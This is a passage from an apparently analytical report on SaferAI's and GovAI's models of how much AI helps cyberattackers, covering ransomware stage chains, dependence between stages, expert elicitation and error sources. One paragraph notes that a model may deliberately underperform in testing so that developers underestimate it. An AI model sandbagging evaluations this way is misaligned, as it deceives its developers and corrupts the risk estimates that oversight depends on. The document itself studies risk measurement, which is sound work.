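In the human experts' estimates, most of the uplift in success per attempt from late-2025 AI came from Privilege Escalation, and little came from Lateral Movement. Privilege Escalation was the bigger bottleneck of the two before AI, but Lateral Movement was the bigger one with AI. Both results occurred because AI made Privilege Escalation easier. Initial Access remained the second-largest bottleneck with late-2025 AI but became relatively less important at the saturated level.

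Even the order of the bottlenecks at baseline depends on how an analyst summarises the estimates. By their most likely values, Lateral Movement (65 per cent) is harder than Privilege Escalation (70 per cent), the opposite of what SaferAI reports. This is probably because the range for Privilege Escalation extends down to 25 per cent, which pulls its average well below 70, while the range for Lateral Movement is symmetrical around 65.

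### Using and extending the models

SaferAI warns against using its numbers directly for decisions without further validation. It considers them illustrative and better suited to setting priorities than to forecasting losses. Simulated experts are still experimental, and SaferAI had not yet tested the models against real incident data when it presented the results. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out most dependencies between risk factors.

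SaferAI has since been working to supplement the two benchmarks with other indicators, including tests on simulated networks, records of what AI systems do during tests, and reports of real incidents. Murray and colleagues had already said that the most comprehensive evidence comes from expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour and from trials of people working with and without AI, but they used benchmarks because those studies are expensive and soon out of date. A test on a simulated network would also be harder to fit into the present models, because it covers several stages at once and each factor now depends on a single benchmark.

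Other chains are much shorter. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm occurs if someone does. Analysts choose broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures. The last probability covers an entire intrusion, so the method cannot separate help at an easy stage from help at a hard one. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses expert estimates of how much damage worms would do if one particular capability became widely available, and it does not chain every stage either.

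## What if the stages are not independent?

The product rule requires independence if the stage probabilities are averages over all attacks or all targets, but not if each is conditional on success at the earlier stages. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional probabilities, so its model does not formally assume independence. The experts' estimates may still be closer to averages because of how they understood the question and what data they had.

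### Conditioning on the stage before

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each stage on the assumption that the attacker has passed the previous one. They argue that this is equivalent to assuming success at all the earlier stages, because an attack that fails at any stage fails overall. That reason is not enough by itself. The shortcut is safe when an attacker cannot attempt a stage without first passing every stage before it. Passing stage 3 then implies having passed stages 1 and 2, so

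P(s4 given s3) = P(s4 given s1, s2 and s3).

Estimating a stage's probability by assuming only that the previous stage succeeded is unreliable if the modeller's order differs from the attacker's. SaferAI's small-company ransomware model lists Collection, then Command and Control, then Exfiltration. An attacker can have a working control channel without having collected any files, so an expert who estimates Exfiltration by assuming only that the channel works is including some attacks that have no files to send out.

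It also fails if an expert pictures each stage separately, as though someone had placed the attacker there. Security testers often work like this, starting from a machine that the client lets them use inside its network. Their success rate at stage 3 then covers all the clients, including those that would have stopped a real attacker at stage 1.

### Soft and hard targets

Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all targets are soft. An attacker passes each stage with probability 0.9 against a soft target and 0.3 against a hard one. The stages are independent for any one target. Averaged over all targets, the chance of passing each stage is 0.6.

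Multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent. The true figure is the average of the two groups' own products, (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2, or 29.6 per cent. The quality of the defences is a common cause, a shared factor that makes several stages succeed or fail together. Each stage the attacker passes removes more hard targets than soft ones, so the later stages become easier:

| Stage | Soft targets among those reached | Chance of passing, given all earlier stages | Attempts still going afterwards |
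|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% |

Now suppose testers try every stage on every target, and an analyst conditions each stage only on the one before. Of the targets that fall at any given stage, three quarters are soft, so the chance of passing the next stage is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The analyst's estimate for the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.75⁴, or 19 per cent. This is better than multiplying the averages, but it ignores successes before the previous stage, which are further evidence that the target is soft.

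Stages 4 and 5 look easy in the table only because few hard targets are left by then. Across all targets, they are as difficult as stage 1. But their success rates in the table are both above 85 per cent, the cut-off at which SaferAI stops asking how much AI would help.

### The effect on uplift

Multiplying the averages makes success per attempt too low in this example, but it can make uplift either too low or too high.

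| What AI changes | Uplift from multiplying averages | True uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets: stage 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| Hard targets: all five stages rise from 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.05 | 1.13 |
| Soft targets: stage 1 rises from 0.9 to 1 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Soft targets: all five stages rise from 0.9 to 1 | 1.49 | 1.69 |

Nearly all successful attacks are on soft targets, so AI help against hard targets adds few successes unless it is large at every stage. Averages over all targets don't show this difference between soft and hard targets.

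Exact conditional probabilities don't solve the problem if the analyst updates only the stage that AI improves. In the first row, the chance of passing stage 1 rises from 60 to 90 per cent, so an analyst who leaves the other four conditional probabilities unchanged will report an uplift of 1.5. But the attacker now reaches stage 2 against as many hard targets as soft ones, so the chance of passing stage 2 falls from 75 to 60 per cent, and the later stages get harder too. A stage's headroom limits uplift only if the other stages' probabilities don't change.

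SaferAI fixes four stages of the small-company model at their baseline values. This leaves out any AI help at those stages, which makes the estimated uplift too low. But if AI also gets attackers past the early defences of better-protected companies, those four stages should become harder, and keeping them fixed makes the estimate too high. It isn't clear which error is larger.

### How far could dependence move the result?

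An analyst who has only unconditional probabilities, and no idea how the stages are linked, can still put limits on success per attempt. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n stages,

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(success) ≤ the smallest p.

The upper bound holds because no attacker can pass all the stages more often than the hardest one. Success reaches it when every attack that could pass the hardest stage would pass the others too. At the lower bound, failures overlap as little as possible, so they stop as many attacks as they can. For three stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the two extremes and independence compare as follows:

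| How the stages are linked | Success per attempt | After AI perfects one stage |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide (lower bound) | 70% | 80% |
| Independent | 72.9% | 81% |
| Failures always coincide (upper bound) | 90% | 90% |

At the upper bound, the weakest-stage rule described earlier applies, so perfecting one of three equally hard stages does not change the chance of overall success. At the lower bound, each percentage point gained at any stage raises that chance by one percentage point.

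The nine uncertain stages of the small-company baseline have success probabilities between 50 and 90 per cent. If those figures were unconditional, success per attempt could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. The lower bound is 0 because the nine failure probabilities add up to 225 per cent, so every attempt could fail at some stage. The upper bound is the success probability of the hardest stage, Execution.

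Suppose AI perfected every stage except Execution. If the stages are independent, success per attempt rises from 6.4 to 50 per cent, a 7.8-fold uplift. If success is already at the upper bound, it stays at 50 per cent. Both cases have the same stage probabilities and the same AI help, so whether uplift at the non-bottleneck stages matters depends only on the assumption about dependence.

SaferAI intends each stage's figure to be conditional on success at the earlier stages. If the figures are conditional, multiplying them gives the right overall probability and the bounds are irrelevant. However, some of the evidence behind them is not conditional. For instance, the 90 per cent for Collection rests partly on the share of all small businesses that encrypt their data. Businesses where an intruder has already run code and moved between machines probably encrypt less often, which would make the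 right figure for Collection higher.

### Common causes in reactor safety

Nuclear plants have several safeguards, all of which must fail before a serious accident can happen. An intrusion likewise succeeds only if every defence in its path fails. In both cases, a common cause that defeats several defences at once makes total failure more likely than the product of the separate failure rates.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) devoted an appendix to such "common mode" failures, in the same volume as the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study*. In one of its examples, an operator must switch on four backup pumps. An operator who forgets the first will probably forget the others, so four pumps give much less protection than they seem to.

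The study used the smallest single failure probability as an upper bound, the same as Fréchet's. Its lower bound was the product of the probabilities, as if the failures were independent. This is higher than Fréchet's lower bound and makes sense only if the failures tend to happen together. Without better information, the study used the geometric midpoint of the two bounds. For example, two sets of amplifiers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly calibrated. The chance that both were wrong lay between one in a million and one in a thousand, and the midpoint is about 3 in 100,000.

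Harold Lewis's review committee objected strongly to the midpoint in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Its example was three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the reactor to shut it down. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. The study's upper figure, which assumed that one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, was one in a million. The geometric midpoint is one in a billion, about 500 times lower than the ordinary average. The committee wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." Where data were lacking, it preferred to see only the bounds, provided they were narrow enough to be useful.

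The same procedure would be less arbitrary for the ransomware baseline, because the two figures are much closer together. The upper bound of 50 per cent is only about eight times the product of 6.4 per cent, whereas the upper figure for the control rods was a million times the lower one. The geometric midpoint for ransomware is 18 per cent, and the ordinary average is 28 per cent.

The reactor team also used the upper bound as a quick check. If even the worst case hardly changed the estimate for a whole system, they did not analyze the dependence further. They needed an answer only to within a factor of ten or so, and in many cases dependence made no difference at that precision. An error of a factor of eight would also fit easily within SaferAI's range for annual damage, in which the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. But SaferAI's stage estimates for late-2025 AI imply that success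 per attempt rises by a factor of only 1.63, so an error that is tolerable in an estimate of total damage can be larger than the uplift itself.

Lewis and his committee could not say whether the study's overall accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that it understated the uncertainty, partly because nobody could quantify common causes well. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the committee's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, is more favourable to the study. It concludes that the study's results were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

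A list of common causes also includes only those the analysts thought of. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study did not identify fire as an important way for accidents to start. The study's later analysis of the fire treated the loss of four relief valves as a random event, although all four relied on the same supply of compressed air, which ran out.

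### What links the stages of an intrusion?

**Attacker skill.** A group that is good at getting in is probably also good at moving around the network. If stage probabilities are averages over skilled and unskilled groups, their product is too low. SaferAI reduces this error by modelling each type of attacker separately. If the two groups in the five-stage example had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the average would still be 0.6, but the true success rate would be 10 per cent instead of 29.6 per cent. The product of the averages would then be too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of 3.8.

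**Defender maturity.** Careless defenders, like skilled attackers, make the product of the stages' average success rates too low an estimate of how often attackers pass every stage. The product is too high if companies neglect one defence to pay for another. Suppose half of them guard the entrance well and the interior badly, so that attackers pass the first stage 30 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, and the other half do the reverse. Each stage's average is 60 per cent, and the product of the averages is 36 per cent, but attackers pass both stages only 27 per cent of the time.

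An attacker who uses the same AI at every stage gains or loses at all of them together. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by making their estimates depend on the AI's benchmark score, which they expect to explain some of the correlation between stages. But the score doesn't measure whether an attacker can get the AI to help. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of five stages from 0.6 to 0.75, but only half of the attackers can get it to help. Those attackers become 3.05 times as likely to complete all five stages, and the others' chances don't change, so the average uplift is a factor of 2.03. An analyst who first averaged the two groups at each stage, giving 0.675, would calculate only 1.80.

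**Detection.** Murray and colleagues give the example of an intruder who gets in but leaves identifiable traces. A pass-or-fail model counts this as a success, even though the traces may make later stages harder. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting in from 0.6 to 0.8 by working faster and less discreetly, but the extra traces lower the chance of moving between machines from 0.65 to 0.45. The chance of passing both stages then falls from 39 to 36 per cent. A model that left the second stage unchanged would predict a rise to 52 per cent.

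Detection also determines whether an attacker can try again. Suppose a single try at each of five stages works with probability 0.6, and an unwatched attacker can try each stage up to three times. That attacker has a 0.936 chance of passing each stage and a 72 per cent chance of passing all five. A watched attacker, whose first failure ends the attack, has a 7.8 per cent chance of passing all five. If half of the targets are watched, the overall success rate is 40 per cent, but multiplying the average stage probabilities gives 27 per cent.

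Errors in the estimates can also have a common cause. AI developers may underestimate what a model can do because they did not test it hard enough, or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once modellers include it, because it would make all the risk models too optimistic. If the true probability of each of five stages is 10 per cent higher than its estimate, in relative terms, the true product is 61 per cent higher, whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel out.

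### Attempts, success and damage

The same difficulty arises when a modeller multiplies attempts, success per attempt and damage. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of group:

| | Attempts per year | Success per attempt | Damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 300 | 10% | $1.2 million |
| Unskilled groups | 100 | 2% | $0.4 million |
| Simple average | 200 | 6% | $0.8 million |

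Multiplying the simple averages gives $9.6 million a year per group. The true average is higher, at $18.4 million, because the skilled groups attack more often, succeed more often and do more damage each time.

Using the right averages removes the error, just as using conditional probabilities does for the stages. The success rate across all attempts is 8 per cent, and the average damage per successful attack is $1.15 million. Multiplying 200 attempts by these two figures gives $18.4 million. SaferAI defines its damage factor as damage per successful attack, which is the right average if the data come from a representative set of victims.

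Attacks can also be less likely to succeed where they would do more damage, because larger companies lose more in an attack but tend to have better defences. If attackers succeed 10 per cent of the time against companies that lose $0.4 million, and 2 per cent of the time against an equal number that lose $1.2 million, the average damage per attempt is $32,000. Multiplying the average success rate (6 per cent) by the average loss ($0.8 million) gives $48,000, which is 50 per cent too high.

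Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between success per attempt and the number of attackers, although a higher chance of success should attract more people. If AI raises success per attempt by half and this attracts 20 per cent more groups of the same kind, successful attacks rise by 80 per cent. Their experts could allow for this, since they estimate the number of groups separately for each level of AI capability, but an expert who thinks only about whether AI makes attacks easier to learn would miss it.

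### Putting the common cause into the model

A modeller who knows what links the stages can add it to the model as a "common parent", a variable such as attacker skill that affects several stages. When the cause is unknown, a copula can do a similar job. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. It lets the modeller choose how strongly the stages move together without changing the probability of any single stage. For five stages that each succeed 60 per cent of the time, a common type, the Gaussian copula, gives these results:

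| Correlation between every pair of stages | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 60% |

Murray and colleagues describe both methods but say they decided against them in their cyber models "for simplicity". This is hard to reconcile with their later statement that they handle shared causes such as attacker skill by adding common parents. The benchmark scores do act as common parents in their model. But a common parent links the stages only while its value varies, and an analyst who wants results for a particular AI system fixes the score. After that, nothing in the model represents the difference between a skilled group and an unskilled one.

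Leaving out copulas is reasonable if the stage probabilities really are conditional. A copula starts from unconditional probabilities, so applying one to conditional estimates would count the dependence twice. Using a copula would also require a correlation that nobody has measured.

The case for a shared variable is stronger for the experts' own uncertainty. SaferAI uses one expert's estimates in each round of its simulation but draws a separate value for each stage. Suppose an expert doesn't know how good typical defences are, and thinks the probability of success is equally likely to be 0.9 at all five stages or 0.3 at all five. Separate draws would mix high and low values and give an average success rate of 7.8 per cent. A single draw for all five stages would give 59 per cent half the time and 0.2 per cent the other half, for an average of 29.6 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as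 for a mix of soft and hard targets, but here there is only one kind of target and the expert is unsure how well it is defended.

Pieters and Davarynejad (2015), in *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, object that existing attack trees treat a step's cost and its probability of success as independent, so spending more on a step does not make it more likely to work. They make the probability depend on how much the attacker invests, then look for the attacker's best way to invest. A fixed budget links the steps, because money spent on one is not available for another.

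Skill can link the stages in a similar way, except that using it at one stage doesn't use it up. Suppose each stage has a difficulty d, each attacker has a single level of skill k, and the chance of passing a stage is 1 / (1 + e^(d − k)). If AI raises an attacker's skill by one unit, the odds of passing every stage rise by the same factor, about 2.7. For an attacker who passes three stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the effect is:

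| Stage | Before | After | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 96% | 1.07 |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 1.46 |
| Hard | 10% | 23% | 2.32 |
| All three | 4.5% | 16.3% | 3.62 |

If AI raises general skill, a rise of six percentage points at the easy stage is a sign of a much larger rise at the hard stage. An evaluator who tested the AI only at the easy stage would see just the small rise and might dismiss it.

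## How much do the choice of stages and the way experts are asked matter?

An evaluator who dismisses a small rise in the success rate at an easy stage may miss a large effect on the whole attack. SaferAI's models could miss such an effect because SaferAI does not ask experts how much AI would help at stages that attackers already pass at least 85 per cent of the time. The results also depend on how the modeller divides the attack into stages, how the model combines uncertain answers, and who gives those answers.

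### The 85 per cent rule

In the small-company ransomware model, the rule keeps Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration at their baseline values. The table compares perfect AI help at all four stages with perfect help at each stage the experts did consider.

| Stage made certain to succeed | Success per attempt | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1 |
| Execution | 12.8% | 2.00 |
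| The four fixed stages together | 10.9% | 1.71 |
| Initial Access | 10.7% | 1.67 |
| Lateral Movement | 9.8% | 1.54 |
| Privilege Escalation | 9.1% | 1.43 |
| Impact | 8.0% | 1.25 |

As a group, the fixed stages leave more room for improvement than any single stage except Execution.

The simulated experts estimated that late-2025 AI would remove between 12 and 22 per cent of the failures at each of the five stages they considered. If it also removed 17 per cent of the failures at the four fixed stages, the uplift in success per attempt would be 1.80 instead of 1.63. If AI removed half of the failures at the fixed stages, those stages alone would contribute an uplift of 1.32. Holding these four stages fixed therefore probably made little difference to the late-2025 estimate, but it matters more for the stronger AI that the model is also meant to cover.

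The rule gives SaferAI a shorter questionnaire. Each stage requires five estimates per expert in each round, so including the four excluded stages would have meant 70 estimates instead of 50. SaferAI could instead combine stages. Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration come one after another in the model, and their probabilities multiply to 0.69. Asking about them as a single stage would add only five estimates, and that stage would be slightly harder than Privilege Escalation.

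Discovery and Exfiltration are also exactly at the 85 per cent cut-off. SaferAI thinks the true value for either could be as low as 70 per cent, so an estimate of 84 per cent for each would have been just as defensible, and the experts would then have had to consider both stages.

### Splitting, adding and dropping stages

The rule would exempt even the hardest stage if a modeller divided it into enough steps. Execution succeeds half the time, but if it were split into five equally hard steps, each would succeed 87 per cent of the time, and the modeller would not estimate AI's effect on any of them. If the modeller split all five estimated stages into a total of 14 equally hard steps, every step would succeed more than 85 per cent of the time. The model would then show no uplift in success per attempt, however capable the AI. Limiting the joint headroom of all the exempted stages would avoid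 this.

Splitting a stage into steps leaves the chain's overall probability unchanged only if the experts' estimates for the steps multiply to the estimate they would have given for the whole stage. If Execution is split into five steps and experts put each at 80 per cent instead of 87, the probability for the stage falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

Adding a stage that attackers don't need also makes the product, and so the forecast of damage, too low. It distorts the uplift only if AI changes that stage. Murray and colleagues left out Persistence. They cite one report that 82 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2022 included some form of it, but another that attackers now take an average of about 17 hours to reach the ransom demand, which may be too little time to need it. If they had included it with an 80 per cent chance of success and changed nothing else, success per attempt would have fallen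 from 6.4 to 5.1 per cent, and annual damage from $102 million to about $82 million. The uplift would still have been 1.63 if AI didn't affect the new stage, or 1.84 if AI raised its chance of success to 90 per cent.

The choice of stages also defines what counts as success. SaferAI gives a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays, but applies it only to the ransom, not to success per attempt. If payment were a required stage, success per attempt would be 1.9 per cent. Leaving payment out of the stages makes sense for a model of damage, because victims who refuse to pay still bear the cost of recovery.

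### Stages set at 100 per cent

SaferAI sets Reconnaissance and Resource Development at 100 per cent and leaves out Defense Evasion, so it relies on the experts to count any AI help with these stages when they estimate other factors. For example, in their model of criminals who sell access, Murray and colleagues expect better preparation to make phishing emails more convincing and malware less likely to be caught by security software, which would raise the chances of success at later stages.

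There is some evidence that the simulated experts did this, since they gave better evasion as a reason for a higher chance of success at Execution, and automated reconnaissance as a reason for more attempts. But the model omits some of the help. SaferAI lists seven evasion techniques, counts three mainly under Execution, and leaves out the other four, including disabling security software, because it considers them inessential.

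The 85 per cent rule makes the problem worse. Suppose better evasion raises the chance of passing each of the eight stages after Initial Access by a relative 3 per cent. The true uplift is 1.27. But the rule holds the chances at four of those stages fixed, so even an expert who remembers to count evasion at every stage can report an uplift of only 1.13.

### The most likely value of a product

SaferAI asks experts for the most likely value (the mode) of each factor. Murray and colleagues say that experts tend to report this value anyway and find it easier to estimate accurately than other kinds of average. But multiplying the modes of several factors does not give the mode of their product.

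Suppose an expert is unsure about two stages. For each, the expert thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the stage probability is 0.8, a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.4 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.2. If the two are independent, the possibilities for the product are:

| Chance of passing both stages | How likely the expert thinks it is |
|---|---|
| 64% | 16% |
| 32% | 24% |
| 16% | 33% |
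| 8% | 18% |
| 4% | 9% |

The mode for each stage is 0.8, and multiplying the modes gives 64 per cent. But the mode of the product is 16 per cent, because several combinations lead to 16 per cent and only one leads to 64. The mean for each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the means does give the mean of the product, 25 per cent.

The gap usually widens with more stages and greater uncertainty. That would explain why SaferAI's simulation puts the mode of success per attempt with late-2025 AI at 1.6 per cent, although the modes of the nine uncertain stages multiply to about 11 per cent. (Using the stated baseline values for the four fixed stages gives about 10 per cent instead, because the curves SaferAI fitted to them peak at slightly different values.)

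SaferAI doesn't say whether the 1.6 per cent includes the chance that the victim pays, but its damage figures suggest that it doesn't. The most likely ransom is 0.89 times the most likely recovery cost. If success required payment, the annual totals for ransoms and recovery would be in roughly the same proportion. Instead, the ransom total is only 0.26 times the recovery total, about what we would expect if only the ransom depended on a payment chance of around 30 per cent. Even if success did include payment, that wouldn't fully explain the 1.6 per cent, because the product of the modes would be 3.7 per cent, still more than twice as high.

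The mode is also a poor measure of uplift, because it changes when experts become more or less certain. Between late-2025 AI and AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks, the mode of success per attempt rises from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent, a factor of 2.7, while the product of the stage modes rises only from 11 to 14 per cent. The difference is partly because the experts raised their low estimates. At Execution, for example, the low end of the range rose from 10 to 23 per cent while the mode hardly moved. SaferAI's main results avoid this problem by comparing means. Murray and colleagues also warn that combining modes directly is unsound.

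### How small declines became a fall in risk

Using means has its own problem, because small declines compound just as small gains do. This helps explain why expected damage fell in two of the nine scenarios. In the espionage scenario, all four main risk factors fell when the attackers had late-2025 AI, although the simulated experts thought a leading state's hackers could limit any trouble that AI tools caused them. If each of the four factors falls by 5 per cent, expected damage falls by 19 per cent.

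The mean can fall even if the expert thinks AI makes no difference. In the earlier example, a baseline of 1 to 49 groups, most likely 10, had a mean of 15. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a narrower range, from 5 to 15, the mean falls by a third, to 10. If the means for attempts per group and damage per attack also fall by a third, expected annual damage falls by 70 per cent, although every most likely value is unchanged.

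Murray and colleagues found this narrowing even though they had shown the simulated experts the baseline ranges. The same problem lowered individual factors in other scenarios where total damage rose, so the uplift estimates there may be too low.

Damage could really fall if attackers rely on a tool that misleads them. But attackers who notice that a tool doesn't help can stop using it, so the fall would last only if they didn't notice. SaferAI could separate the two explanations by asking experts how much AI multiplies each factor and applying the answer to the baseline range. An expert who expected no change would then leave the mean at 15.

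### Human and simulated experts

In the small-company ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

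The agreement on probabilities offers limited reassurance, because a high baseline leaves little room to disagree. If the baseline is 70 per cent, any expert who expects AI to help must answer between 70 and 100 per cent. Small differences also compound across stages. If the simulated experts were 6 per cent too low at each of the five estimated stages, their success per attempt would be 27 per cent too low, which is a large error when the estimated uplift is only 63 per cent. For quantities, being 70 per cent too low on just two factors would reduce the total to about one-eleventh of the correct figure.

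A few extreme answers may account for much of the gap. The human experts' average increase in damage was above the 75th percentile of their distribution, so a minority of very high values must have pulled it up. SaferAI weights the nine human experts equally, so one expert with an extreme view supplies a ninth of the samples. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task linked to a factor. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. They should have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between range width and distance from the average was only 0.38 on average, and as low as 0.08 for one expert.

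The two groups answered slightly different questions. The human experts considered five tasks from each benchmark and the simulated experts considered ten, so SaferAI had to use different tasks to represent late-2025 AI. On Cybench, the task for the human experts had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the task for the simulated experts had taken 43. The human experts expected more damage even though they assumed weaker AI on that benchmark.

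The simulated experts' reasoning also shows the risk of asking about one stage at a time. They described the 50 per cent baseline for Execution as high and concluded that this stage is not usually the main bottleneck, but it is the hardest stage in the model. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from AI that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts' estimates of total damage rose steadily with the difficulty of the task, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together.

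The choice of benchmark may also affect which stages seem to matter. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench ones. SaferAI linked Lateral Movement to Cybench, although it thought neither benchmark was a good fit. If it had used BountyBench instead, the experts might have expected AI to help more at that stage.

Murray and colleagues think their simulated experts may have underestimated total damage in all nine scenarios. Nobody has data that would show whether the simulated or the human experts are closer to the truth, so the human estimates can't be used to judge how accurate the simulated ones are.

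### Do people guess too high or too low?

Psychologists have found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the chance of all the events happening to be too close to the chance of each one, and that they underestimated the chance of at least one happening for the same reason.

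Experts can still make this error within a single tactic, even though a chain model multiplies across tactics for them. SaferAI asks for one probability per tactic, even if the attacker has to use the tactic several times. If an intruder has to move between machines three times and each move works 85 per cent of the time, all three work only 61 per cent of the time. An expert who thinks mainly of a single move will give too high an answer. If the attacker can choose among several techniques and needs only one to work, thinking mainly of one technique will make the answer too low.

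Expertise may not solve the problem. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people with more experience of the individual events gave estimates that tracked the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. The size of the error also depends on the task. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies to judge such probabilities. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, discuss the more extreme mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. People make this mistake at least 80 per cent of the time for some pairs of events and rarely for others.

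Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, warned of the opposite error, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

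Yudkowsky blamed three habits for forecasts of this kind. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough for what success at the earlier stages would reveal. They overlook other routes to the outcome, though he didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic may also be tempted to list more stages.

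One surprising victory doesn't prove that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent is better evidence of a mistake, because it concerns what to believe after the early successes. It is hard to imagine, before those successes happen, being so surprised by them.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and knew of no other route that was nearly as likely. He agreed that such forecasts deserve less trust because it is hard to imagine a series of successes. But he argued that listing the steps helps people avoid being too optimistic about plans. He also pointed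 out that businesses use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing the overall rate.

Kaufman's business example works partly because a company can count how many people reach each step and how many continue. Those counts give the conditional probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them by imagining that the earlier steps succeeded. Ransomware modellers have no such counts, so their situation is closer to Silver's. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional probabilities, but the experts may still not adjust their estimates enough for the earlier successes.

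Misremembering past cases can cause both kinds of error. Suppose an expert judges probabilities by recalling past cases and misremembers the outcome of one in ten. The expert's average estimate of a true probability p is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is closer to one half than p is. If SaferAI's baseline values were true, the chance of passing all nine uncertain stages would be 6.4 per cent. This expert would say 15 per cent if asked for that chance directly, but would give answers that multiply to only 3.6 per cent if asked about each stage separately.

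The uplift would be much less distorted, because the errors lower both the baseline and the estimate with AI and so partly cancel. If the simulated experts' late-2025 probabilities were also true, the real uplift would be 1.63, and the misremembering expert's stage estimates would give 1.50.

If experts prefer middling probabilities, that would also weaken the case against the 85 per cent rule. If an attacker who reaches any of the four fixed stages really has a 97 per cent chance of passing it, the success rate per attempt is 9.7 per cent instead of 6.4. Perfect AI help at all four stages would then raise the success rate by only 13 per cent, not 71.

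## Is it better to chain stages, model one bottleneck, or ask for the total?

Estimating fewer stages can reduce the errors that build up along a chain. John Halstead and Luca Righetti of GovAI do this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) by concentrating on one bottleneck. They also asked their respondents for the overall risk directly, so readers can compare the two approaches.

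### GovAI's model

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think the main obstacle to making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", which is code that can remotely take over software used on more than 10 million systems, with a high level of control and without any action by the victim.

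Their model has three factors:

expected damage = capability × willingness × damage per attack.

Capability is the chance that a given type of attacker could launch a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker of that type would do so if able. The types follow RAND's five levels, from lone hobbyists to the most capable states.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that states such as North Korea and Iran have about a 33 per cent chance of being able to launch a worm and a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being willing to. For the United States, China and Russia, the estimates are about 95 per cent and 1 to 5 per cent. Multiplying capability by the midpoint for willingness gives the first group a 1.2 per cent chance of launching a worm in a given year and the second group a 2.9 per cent chance. The chance of an attack from at least one group is therefore 1 − (0.988 × 0.971),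 or about 4 per cent. If an attack cost $30 billion, the expected damage from these states would be about $1.2 billion a year.

The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might either prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

The most capable states have a headroom of only 1.05, so AI can add much to the risk only through weaker attackers. Halstead and Righetti test a scenario about lone professionals, in which a study finds that access to frontier AI enables 25 per cent of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, they assume that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

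### Is exploit development really the bottleneck?

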